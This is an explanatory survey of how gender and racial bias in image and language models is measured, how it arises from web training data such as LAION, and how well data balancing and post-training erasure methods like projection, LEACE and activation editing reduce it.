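*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) lists several studies that used CLIP to identify gender in generated pictures. Despite CLIP's high scores, any bias in its labelling affects these studies' measurements of other models.

### Can anyone read gender or race from a face?

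A more basic objection is that appearance doesn't determine a person's gender or race. Both depend partly on how people identify themselves, and racial categories differ between countries. A person in a generated image has no identity to check a label against. Defenders of these audits answer that the audits measure how viewers are likely to see the person, which is what matters if pictures spread stereotypes.

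Viewers don't always agree on a person's race, though. Mucher and colleagues had two team members classify 300 pictures by race. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, and their average agreement with the Gemini model that classified the full set was 0.72. Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category, which Gemini often chose for people the humans considered white. *EquiSteer* (2026) likewise found that two annotators disagreed about race roughly as often with each other as with the best model, an uncertainty that a better classifier can't remove.

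*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compares generated pictures without assigning anyone a gender or race. The researchers wrote 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", and collected 2,040 pictures from three generators. A model that answers questions about images turned each picture into an embedding, and an algorithm grouped the embeddings into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 professions and assigned each picture to a cluster. If most pictures of doctors fell into two or three clusters while pictures of cleaners were spread over ten, the generator would show less variety among doctors than among cleaners.

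The clusters can capture combinations such as a particular ethnicity and gender, and no picture needs a definite label. But the method still uses group names in the first set of prompts. If a generator draws every "Latina woman" in the same stereotyped way, the clusters will reflect that stereotype. The method can compare professions or generators, but it can't show whether the images of a profession match its workforce, because labour statistics aren't broken down by visual cluster.

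For that comparison, Luccioni and colleagues used a captioning model and counted gendered words. Averaged over the professions, women make up 47% of the American workforce, but they accounted for 38% of the gendered captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. This method has the original problem again, because the counts depend on which people the captioning model labels as women.

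Skin tone is easier to define because a program can measure it from the pixels of the face. Balestri corrected each picture for lighting, masked out the eyes and lips, and matched the main skin colour to standard scales. The people in Gemini's pictures had darker skin on average than those in GPT's, although the racial shares were nearly identical. But Gemini showed mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, and the program may have measured some of it as darker skin.

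Researchers can also name the group in the prompt and study how the generator depicts it. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) did this with 27 systems, using prompts that combined terms such as "Nigerian", "female" and "lawyer". This design can reveal differences in how groups look in the images, but not how often a group appears by default.

Mucher and colleagues measured how varied each group's faces were by averaging the cosine similarity between face embeddings. For Imagen, the average was 0.405 among the darkest-skinned faces and 0.183 among somewhat lighter ones, which suggests that the darkest-skinned people looked more alike. However, the darkest group had only 40 pictures, and the face-embedding model may be worse at distinguishing dark-skinned faces. Running the same test on real photographs would help show whether the similarity comes from Imagen's pictures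 or from the embedding model.

### Models that both interpret and generate images

Some newer models can both answer questions about images and generate them. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called IRIS to measure bias in both tasks and tested seven such models on 52 occupations. In the interpretation task, they checked whether accuracy and answers differed between groups. In the generation task, a classifier estimated the gender, age and skin tone of the people in the pictures. The benchmark uses two references. One is equal treatment or equal shares, and the other is workforce statistics from the United States and Europe. Higher scores in the table mean less bias.

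| Model | Equality, interpretation | Equality, generation | Match to real world, interpretation | Match to real world, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 71.5 | 82.6 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| BLIP3-o | 62.1 | 35.3 | 74.8 | 34.7 |
| Harmon | 74.4 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 32.8 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 42.5 |
| Show-o | 68.3 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 68.2 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 62.4 |
| VILA-U | 39.9 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 40.7 |

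Across the seven models, scores for interpretation and generation are only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.14 for equality and −0.11 for the match to the real world. A good score in one task does not guarantee a good score in the other. BLIP3-o, for example, had the best real-world score in interpretation and the worst in generation. However, seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and some difference is expected because the scores combine different measures in each task.

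The classifier was only 88% accurate on difficult test images. As with StyleGAN2, its errors can make a demographically uneven generator look more balanced, particularly if the generated faces are blurred or distorted. Some of the differences in the generation scores may therefore reflect image quality rather than bias.

Zhao and colleagues also looked inside two of the models to find where the bias arose. Using association tests and related measures, they found little bias in the encoders, which interpret text and images, with values below 0.06 in BLIP3-o and below 0.05 in Harmon. The bias grew in the layer that passes instructions to the image generator in BLIP3-o, and during the first ten steps of image generation in Harmon. Testing only the encoders would have missed this growth.

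In older generators, the text encoder seems to have mattered more. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine variants in three versions of Stable Diffusion. Differences between the prompts were already present in the text embeddings and persisted in the generated images. An association test on the text encoder might therefore have helped predict bias in Stable Diffusion's images, but not in those from BLIP3-o or Harmon.

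## How does bias get in from web data, and how much does changing the data help?

Most demographic associations in a foundation model start as patterns in its training data. If web pages mention "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he", or mostly put the word next to pictures of women, training moves the vector for "nurse" closer to those for women. Developers can reduce this bias by changing the data before training, but only partly, because a model also picks up associations indirectly, through other words and images.

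### From counts to vectors

GloVe shows the mechanism most clearly because it learns from counts alone. It first builds a table X, in which X_ij is a weighted count of how often word j occurs near word i. Training then looks for the vectors that minimize

J = Σ_i Σ_j f(X_ij) (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

Here w_i is the vector of word i, and u_j is a second vector that represents word j as a neighbour. The numbers b_i and c_j absorb how common the two words are, and f gives more weight to frequent pairs. If training reduced the error to zero, the vector for "nurse" would satisfy

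w_nurse · (u_she − u_he) = log(X_nurse,she / X_nurse,he) − (c_she − c_he)

Suppose "she" and "he" have the same frequency term, and "nurse" occurs 1,000 times near "she" and 100 times near "he". The right-hand side is the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, so the vector for "nurse" has to lean towards "she" by that amount. If the counts were equal, the vector would not lean either way.

The effect is similar in CLIP models, where training on a picture of a woman captioned "nurse" moves the picture's vector and the caption's vector closer together. A picture of a female nurse with a male patient would link the word to both genders, since captions usually describe the whole picture. But *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that only 17% of the images of people in that dataset show both women and men.

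### Deleting the articles behind a score

The most direct way to test whether a document contributes to a WEAT score is to delete it, retrain the embedding and compare the scores. Doing this for every article in a large newspaper archive would take far too long. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated the result without retraining:

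1. Subtract the document's word counts from X.
2. For each WEAT word in the document, calculate how the new counts change the slope of the loss J.
3. Use the curvature of J to estimate how far the word's vector would move.
4. Recalculate the WEAT effect size with the moved vectors.

They treated the neighbour vectors and frequency terms as fixed, which let them update each word separately. To check the estimates, they deleted sets of documents from Simple English Wikipedia and from 20 years of *New York Times* articles, then retrained. The estimated and actual effect sizes agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985). Of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets.

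In the *New York Times* embedding, the association of science with men and the arts with women had an effect size of 1.14. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, about 0.07% of the archive, reversed the association, which is strong evidence that the text causes it. Many of the articles that strengthened the bias, including several obituaries, described the work of male scientists. One that weakened it was about the obstacles women face in astronomy.

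Brunet and colleagues found that deleting ten Wikipedia articles chosen by their method lowered the effect size by 40%, compared with 4% for ten chosen by a simpler method based on counts of the test words. Such counts miss part of the cause because some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

However, reversing the score didn't remove the stereotype from the newspaper. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their WEAT word lists, and a few documents can shift a rare word's vector a lot. A developer could exploit this to lower a WEAT score while leaving most of the bias in place.

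### Who appears in web images

Developers often keep the training data of commercial image models secret, so researchers study the public LAION datasets instead. LAION's creators collected images and captions from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs that didn't seem to match.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled a million image addresses from the largest of these datasets and found 79,902 usable faces. One classifier labelled 57% to 61% of them as men and another labelled more than 70% as men. Both labelled 50% to 60% as White. Women were overrepresented among younger adults and men among older ones. Adding languages changed little, since the multilingual part of the dataset was slightly more racially diverse than the English part but had a larger male majority.

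The researchers give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which covers only random sampling error. The two classifiers differ by about ten points on gender, so classification error is a much larger source of uncertainty. Fewer than half of the sampled web addresses yielded an image, and the missing images may differ from the rest.

The same audit found that angry faces were disproportionately men's and happy ones women's. It measured this with Ducher's Z, which is 0 if two attributes are independent and 1 if they overlap as much as their frequencies allow. The score for men and anger was 0.42, so if 60% of all faces are men's, about 77% of the angry ones are. But one program, with 66% accuracy on its own test set, labelled all the expressions, and it would produce the same pattern if it tended to mislabel men's neutral faces as angry. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues point out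 that the result holds with both demographic classifiers, but this doesn't rule out this error, because both comparisons used the same emotion labels.

Captions also add associations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* retrieved the images whose captions contain any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared in them 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, and Black people 51% more often. People the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected, while White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. The captions don't necessarily call these people criminals, since they may be victims, police officers or actors, but the distinction may hardly matter for a model that learns from co-occurrence.

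### How much of a model's bias do these counts explain?

The same study tested how well counts in LAION-400M predict gender bias in trained models. For each of about 2,600 words for people and their traits, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers took the images whose captions contain the word, left out those showing both genders, and calculated the share that show women. They then measured whether CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women or of men, and fitted a straight line to the two sets of numbers.

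For the larger of two word lists, the line explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on which pictures represented women and men. The fit was best with pictures from LAION. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on related LAION data, the line explained 63% and 64% of the variation in how often each word produced a picture of a woman.

These percentages describe differences between words. Words that appear with more women in the data usually lean further towards women in the model. This doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60% or 70% of the bias, because a model that doubled every lean would fit the line equally well. The researchers also didn't retrain the model on changed data, so this is weaker evidence about causes than the GloVe deletion experiments. The unexplained third may come from indirect co-occurrence, labelling errors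 or amplification during training. Fitting a curve instead of a line explained only one to three percentage points more.

For race, the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't white.

### A comparison of 131 CLIP models

If bias comes mainly from data, models trained on different datasets should differ more in bias than models with different designs. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues tested this in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), using 131 CLIP models with 26 training datasets, 55 architectures and between 102 million and 5 billion parameters.

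The researchers gave every model 26 association tests. Each test uses pleasantness as the attribute and one of five pairs of targets: flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, European Americans and African Americans, women and men, or young and old people. Some tests use only pictures, some use only text, and some compare pictures with text. The researchers represented pleasantness with the 25 words and 25 pictures that people had rated most positive, and the 25 of each that people had rated most negative.

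This gave 3,406 effect sizes, and 79% were in the direction the researchers expected from studies of people. The average effect size was large for instruments (1.49) and flowers (1.34), small for gender (0.36, with women as the more pleasant group) and race (0.25), and close to zero for age (0.01).

A regression then estimated how effect sizes depend on training dataset family, architecture family, parameter count and dataset size, with a separate baseline for each kind of test. The table shows how much higher effect sizes were for models trained on other datasets than for models trained on Conceptual 12M, a small dataset whose creators had replaced people's names with a "person" marker. All the differences are significant at the 0.01 level.

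| Dataset family | How its creators chose the pairs | Difference in effect size |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | A neural network picked them from CommonPool | 0.61 |
| CommonPool | From Common Crawl, in several sizes | 0.40 |
| Merged-2B | From a mix of public sources | 0.40 |
| WebLI | From the web, in over 100 languages | 0.39 |
| DataComp | Filters picked them from CommonPool | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's WebImageText | By looking for listed words and names | 0.35 |
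| LAION | CLIP judged that image and text matched | 0.33 |
| MetaCLIP | From Common Crawl, balanced across a list of concepts | 0.31 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset predicts bias best, and that filtering data for higher accuracy tends to increase bias. No architecture family had a significant effect on bias, nor did the number of parameters or dataset size.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. DFN, which was designed for accuracy, has the highest coefficient. But DataComp is also a filtered selection from CommonPool, and its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's. The CommonPool family includes some filtered versions too, so the comparison is less clear. The case against filtering therefore rests largely on the DFN family.

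The regression probably also overstates its precision, because each model contributes 26 scores that are unlikely to be independent and the formula has no term for the individual model. The effect of a dataset's size is hard to separate from the effect of which dataset it is, since some families come in only one or two sizes.

The study also correlated effect sizes with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. It summarizes the correlations between bias and performance as 0.3 to 0.8, but nearly all of the positive ones come from the tests on flowers and instruments, where they range from 0.44 to 0.82. A more accurate model separates flowers from insects more cleanly, which few people would call a harmful bias. Among the tests on people, the only positive correlation reported was for race in pictures (0.35). Two correlations for gender were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), so in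 those tests more accurate models favoured women less. Since the average model favoured women, some of the more accurate ones may have been closer to neutral.

Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so a dataset that teaches a model ordinary associations better will get a higher coefficient in the table even if it adds no prejudice. The correlations are all with accuracy, and the study did not measure whether any of the models treated people unfairly.

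### Do larger datasets dilute bias?

Collecting more data from the same source should not change an association much. If a dataset doubles in size with the same mix of pages, "nurse" occurs twice as often near "she" and twice as often near "he", so the ratio is unchanged. More data would mainly make the vectors of rare words more reliable. A larger dataset should be less biased only if the added pages differ from the existing ones.

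When LAION grew from 400 million image-caption pairs to 2 billion, the added captions seem to have been slightly more hateful. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the English part of the larger one. The share flagged as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. The increase is statistically clear but small, and the dataset's growth may not be the cause, because the creators had also loosened their filter by lowering the minimum CLIP cosine similarity between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28.

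In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) then tested models trained on the two datasets. They gave each model 597 standardized portraits and eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of men's portraits that each model labelled "criminal" when trained on the smaller dataset and on the larger one.

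| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0 → 49.5 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5 → 79.6 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 88.9 → 9.6 |
| ViT-L-14 (largest) | 12.4 → 77.4 | 1.9 → 71.2 | 8.1 → 61.3 | 0.0 → 28.8 |

With more data, the label became less common in the two smaller models and much more common in the largest one. The gap between groups can grow even when every rate falls, as in ViT-B-32, where the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 points to 46.

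In the largest model, the increase in "criminal" labels for Black, Latino and White men was roughly offset by a fall in "suspicious person" labels, so their total share of crime-related labels changed by no more than about six points. The total rose by 55 points for White women and fell by 50 for Asian men. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or a different prompt could easily reverse their results. The study shows that a larger dataset doesn't reliably reduce harmful labels, but it gives little support for a general rule that larger datasets increase them.

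Other comparisons also give conflicting results on dataset size. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, which compared nine CLIP models in 2022, found less gender bias in those trained on larger datasets. The comparison of 131 models found no significant effect of size. The largest experiment, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), varied the dataset from 1 billion to 100 billion examples while keeping the amount of training the same. The models' tendency to link random images with "male" rather than "female" did not fall, and neither did their associations between gender and occupations, but differences in accuracy between groups shrank. More data may therefore help a model recognize people from less common groups without weakening the stereotypes it has learned.

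### What filters remove

Developers filter web data to remove abusive, sexual or low-quality material, but the filters miss much of it. In the English part of LAION-5B, the hate speech classifier flagged 6.25% of the captions of images that LAION's own filter had marked as unsafe, and 0.24% of the captions of images it had passed. Most images pass, so even the lower rate can leave many hateful captions in the data. If the filter marked 3% of the images as unsafe, more than half of the flagged captions would remain after filtering.

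Filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it for some groups than for others. In their audit of captions, Birhane and colleagues warn that filtering without attention to context can erase the languages and experiences of marginalized people. The crudest filters are lists of banned words. A list that includes a sexual term removes pornography, but it also removes a health page for gay teenagers that uses the term.

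Toxicity classifiers, including Perspective API, can cause the same problem when developers use them as filters. Suppose 1% of the harmless text in a dataset is in African American English. A filter with the error rates that Sap and colleagues found for the label "abusive" (26% for this dialect and 4.5% for white-aligned English) would cut that share to about 0.78%. A model trained on the filtered data would see less of the dialect, even though the removed text was harmless.

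Removing names, as in Conceptual 12M, is a more targeted approach. Ghate and colleagues suggest that it may explain why models trained on that dataset are less biased, but they didn't test this. A model trained without names may be less useful for tasks that need them, such as captioning news photographs.

### Balancing who appears and what they appear with

Instead of removing bad examples, developers can change the proportions of the rest. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, distinguish two kinds of imbalance. Representation bias is the gap between how often a group appears and how often it should:

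RB = max over k of | π_k − E[s_k] |

Here s_k is 1 if an example shows group k and 0 otherwise, and π_k is the target share. Association bias is the difference in how often a label, such as an occupation, appears with members of a group and with everyone else:

AB = max over k and r of | E[y_r | s_k = 1] − E[y_r | s_k = 0] |

Here y_r is 1 if the example has label r. Correcting one of these doesn't correct the other, as an invented dataset of 300 pictures shows.

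| Version of the data | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female engineers | Male engineers | Share of women | Association bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 20 | 180 | 33% | 0.70 |
| Every picture of a woman used twice | 160 | 20 | 40 | 180 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Only the association removed | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| Both corrected | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 |

In the original data, 80% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, so the association bias is 0.70. Using each picture of a woman twice gives equal numbers of women and men, but 80% of the women are still nurses. Deleting pictures until there are as many women as men, and the same share of each are nurses, leaves only 80 of the 300 pictures.

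Alabdulmohsin and colleagues automated the double correction with an algorithm that gives each example a weight q. It looks for weights that meet two conditions for every group and label, within small tolerances:

| E[q (s_k − π_k)] | ≤ ε_R and | E[q (s_k − π_k) y_r] | ≤ ε_D

The first condition sets the groups' shares, and the second removes the correlation between group and label. The researchers then sampled the training data according to the weights. They had to drop only about 10% of the examples, probably because most web images show no one in a listed occupation.

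The researchers trained more than 150 models on the original and balanced data. Balancing reduced both kinds of bias but did not eliminate either. The table shows the results for SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on three sets of photographs. The researchers gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. The score is the difference, in percentage points, between how often it picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

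| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model picked one gender about 69% of the time before balancing and about 65% after. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. In earlier experiments with CLIP on less carefully filtered data, balancing had improved classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers trace this to the removal of pictures of people, which are common in the matching tests but rare in the classification tests.

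Bias can survive balancing partly because a model can also learn it indirectly. Even if women and men appear equally often with the word "pilot", a model may still associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. To address this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also balanced a list of related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This further reduced the models' general preference for one gender but made their associations between gender and occupations worse. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm couldn't meet all the conditions at once, so the added ones interfered with the original ones.

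When the researchers used balanced data only for the last 10% of training, the general preference for one gender fell sharply. Associations between gender and occupation depended on the total share of training that used balanced data, regardless of whether it came first or last. Developers who want to weaken stereotypes about jobs therefore have more reason to balance the data from the start.

### Why nobody can balance everything

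The experiments with balanced data covered gender and a list of occupations. There would quickly be too few examples to do the same for every group and attribute. Two genders, seven racial categories and nine age bands make 126 groups. The LAION-400M study started with 3,710 words for people and their traits, which gives about 467,000 combinations of group and word. Even in LAION-400M, roughly 30% of the words appeared fewer than 100 times, which is less than one picture per group.

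Deleting pictures until every combination of characteristics, such as race, gender and occupation, was equally common would leave almost nothing. Giving more weight to the rare combinations would train the model repeatedly on the same few photographs, and it might learn their peculiarities instead of anything about the group. Balancing each characteristic separately needs far fewer examples, but it can leave combinations uneven. For example, a dataset can have equal numbers of women and men, and of Black and white people, and still show hardly any Black women as engineers.

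Balancing a dataset by demographic group also requires labeling the people in it. In LAION-400M, the classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the people it found, and two human annotators often disagreed about the rest. Errors in these labels carry over into the balanced data.

Not every association should disappear, because a model that linked "pregnant" or "beard" equally with women and men would describe pictures badly. Developers therefore have to choose which associations to balance, then check whether others have become stronger as a result.

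## Can bias be removed from a model that is already trained?

Developers can reduce bias in a trained model, but most methods weaken one sign of it and leave others in place. They can edit the model's vectors or activations, train it further, change its prompts or steer its output. These methods take far less work and computing than balancing the data and training again. However, a developer who aims at a particular bias score may improve that score without reducing the model's bias to the same extent.

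### Subtracting the gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* removes gender from neutral words by projection. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector for a word w is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The product w · g is the word's position along the gender direction, and the formula subtracts that much. The new vector is at right angles to g, so its gender score is zero. The method leaves words such as "mother" gendered, but makes every neutral word equally close to both words in pairs such as "mother" and "father".

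In the invented example below, the first of three coordinates represents gender, and positive values mean female. The gender score is the cosine between an embedding and that coordinate's positive axis.

| Word | Original vector | Gender score | New vector | New gender score | Closest word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, 4, 0) | 0.24 | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | receptionist |
| receptionist | (1, 4, 1) | 0.24 | (0, 4, 1) | 0 | nurse |
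| engineer | (−1, 0, 4) | −0.24 | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | captain |
| captain | (−1, 1, 4) | −0.24 | (0, 1, 4) | 0 | engineer |

All four gender scores fall to zero, but the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" only falls from 0.972 to 0.970. A program could still separate the words that used to score as female from those that used to score as male by comparing the second and third coordinates.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found the same pattern in real embeddings. The study took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words from the Google News embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels then split the words into two groups, which matched the original lean of 99.9% of the words before projection and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on 1,000 projected words predicted the original lean of 4,000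 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before projection. An occupation's number of male-leaning neighbours also still correlated with its original gender score, at 0.61 after projection compared with 0.75 before.

WEAT also still detected the bias when Gonen and Goldberg used first names instead of words such as "girl" and "brother", which projection deals with directly. All three of their gender tests were significant, though the one on science and the arts only barely (p = 0.047). They conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

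Some of this clustering may have little to do with prejudice. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "training camp" and "knee surgery". The clusters may therefore partly separate clothing and family from sport, and removing that difference would remove meaning from the words. But as Gonen and Goldberg point out, a résumé classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could still learn to favour one group of words over the other, even if it never saw an applicant's gender.

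### Erasing what a linear classifier can find

A stronger approach looks for gender wherever a linear classifier can detect it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that they lose the direction the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat until it does no better than chance.

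One round of INLP is usually not enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. Each round also deletes a dimension that may hold other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the groups' average vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed words' nearest neighbours less.

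Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one well-chosen projection can be enough. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) training losses, if and only if all groups have the same average vector. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

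r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

LEACE subtracts the overall mean μ from a vector x and whitens the result with W, so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. It then uses P to keep only the part that correlates with gender, reverses the whitening with W⁺, and subtracts this part from x. For two groups, this removes only one dimension.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure, half of the women have a value of −1 on some coordinate and half have 1, while all men have 0. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression can't use the coordinate to tell them apart. But squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so a nonlinear classifier can still separate them.

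He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to four image encoders, including CLIP, and measured how well linear and nonlinear classifiers could still recover attributes of celebrities' faces, which stood in for sensitive attributes. They measured recovery by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the mathematics guarantees. On new pictures, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and nonlinear ones 0.86 to 0.90.

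A later layer of the model can act as such a nonlinear classifier. Erasing gender in one layer changes the input to the next, so erasers fitted to the original model may no longer work. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase a concept layer by layer, fitting each eraser to the output of the layers already edited. They tested this on parts of speech rather than demographic groups. They note that networks seem to store many features linearly, which would make linear erasure more useful than its guarantee suggests. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

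### Why equal averages can leave unequal treatment

LEACE was better at making gender hard to detect than at reducing bias in decisions. Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's vectors for short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gender gap in recall, the share of each profession's members whom the classifier correctly identified, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, erasing about two-thirds of the improvement.

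One cause is probably a tradeoff proved by He and colleagues. If a task and a sensitive attribute are associated, erasing the attribute by making group averages equal forces a linear classifier either to lose its signal for the task or to score the groups differently within the same class. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women, and a linear score for "nurse" averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons of either gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2, but LEACE requires these averages to be equal. The scores below meet that requirement.

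| Group | Fair score | Score with equal averages for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0.3 |

Women and men now both average 0.5, but female nurses score lower than male nurses. A hospital that shortlisted applicants by this score would disadvantage women, which the original score would not have done.

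In chest X-rays, He and colleagues found a similar drop in performance. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, and erasing information about the tube from the vectors lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Their alternative removes only the tube-related differences among patients with the same diagnosis, and it lowered the AUROC only to 0.865. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube about equally well after either method.

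The alternative suits fairness in decisions better, because it compares people who have the same correct answer. But it requires labels for both the task and the attribute. It also requires a different eraser for each task, so it loses much of the appeal of correcting a foundation model once for all its uses.

### Removing a stereotype without removing knowledge

A model needs to know which names are usually women's to translate and summarize well. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether stereotypes can be removed from the language model Gemma 2 9B without removing this knowledge. They gave the model lists of names or professions and asked it to label each with a race or gender. The labels for names test knowledge, while those for professions reveal stereotypes, since a word like "nurse" doesn't imply a race or gender.

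To find what to remove, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features in two ways: by how much each contributed to the model's answer, and by how closely its activity correlated with a demographic label. They then set the top 100 features in each layer to zero and measured how far the labels for professions were from an equal split:

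KL = Σ P(c) log [ P(c) / R(c) ]

The divergence compares P(c), the share of labels in category c, with R(c), the reference share. For gender, the best result came from removing features chosen by their contribution to gender labels for names. This cut the divergence by 6.1% and slightly improved the labelling of names. The cut is small. If a model labelled 90% of nurses as women, a 6.1% cut in divergence would lower that figure to about 89%. The improvement came from a few professions, such as "cook" and "CEO", while nearly all kept exactly the same score.

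For race, the same approach cut the divergence by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. But it increased the divergence for some jobs, including janitors and carpenters. Other ways of choosing the features did worse. One raised racial bias by more than 95%, and another lowered accuracy on names by 14.5%.

The approach failed on a third task, in which the model stated the education each profession requires. The divergence from United States labour statistics rose by 75.5% because the model answered "bachelor's degree" for too many professions. Using features chosen by correlation reduced the divergence by about 31%.

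Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and demographic knowledge rely on independent mechanisms, yet they also describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognizing race. Their results fit a more modest claim, that some stereotypes can be weakened with little loss of demographic knowledge if a developer finds the right features. Their main figures are the best of many combinations of features and tasks, so they probably overstate what a developer would achieve on a new task.

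Making a model ignore a group can also increase its bias. Shan and Mueller cite research by Sun and colleagues in which safety training made models less aware of race, which increased their implicit bias.

### Editing activations in a hiring test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, obtained better results on a measure of decisions. They had models decide whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, which kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero when the prompts were simple. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

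The gaps appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

To remove it from four open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations while the models ran. For each attribute, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, adjusted for how much each coordinate varies, and scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v to

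v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, every activation gets the value 2. Setting the value to zero instead, as ordinary projection does, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, probably because zero was far from any value they normally use.

The edit brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, whose students are mostly Black. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

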